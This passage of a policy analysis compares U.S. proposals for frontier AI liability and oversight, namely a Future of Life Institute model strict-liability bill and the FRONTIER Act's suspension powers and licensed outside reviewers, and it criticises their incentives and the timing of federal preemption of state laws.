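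*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the AI safety advocacy group Future of Life Institute, summarizes a model bill that takes a simpler approach. Frontier developers would be strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, caused $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. They could not blame the model for acting on its own, and those that release model weights would remain responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Victims would no longer need to prove a defect hidden inside a laboratory, which is an improvement. But the developer in the example would still lose at most $100 billion, so its incentive would hardly change. The summary describes the possible harm as too large for any insurer to absorb, yet it includes no requirement to hold assets or insurance.

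The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before harm occurs. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire licensed outside reviewers. Those reviewers would be immune from suits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, and a reviewer that followed the government's rules could not be found to have done so. Few firms would take the job if one mistake could bankrupt them, but with immunity, a reviewer's main reason to be thorough would be the fear of losing its licence. The bill does not give developers the same immunity.

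The bill's timing is harder to defend. ARI points out that the bill would override state frontier-safety laws immediately, although the market for reviewers would take years to develop. The consumer group Public Knowledge nevertheless endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the override, according to Capitol Releases. Congress could avoid a gap in oversight by keeping each state law in force until the federal review that replaces it is working.
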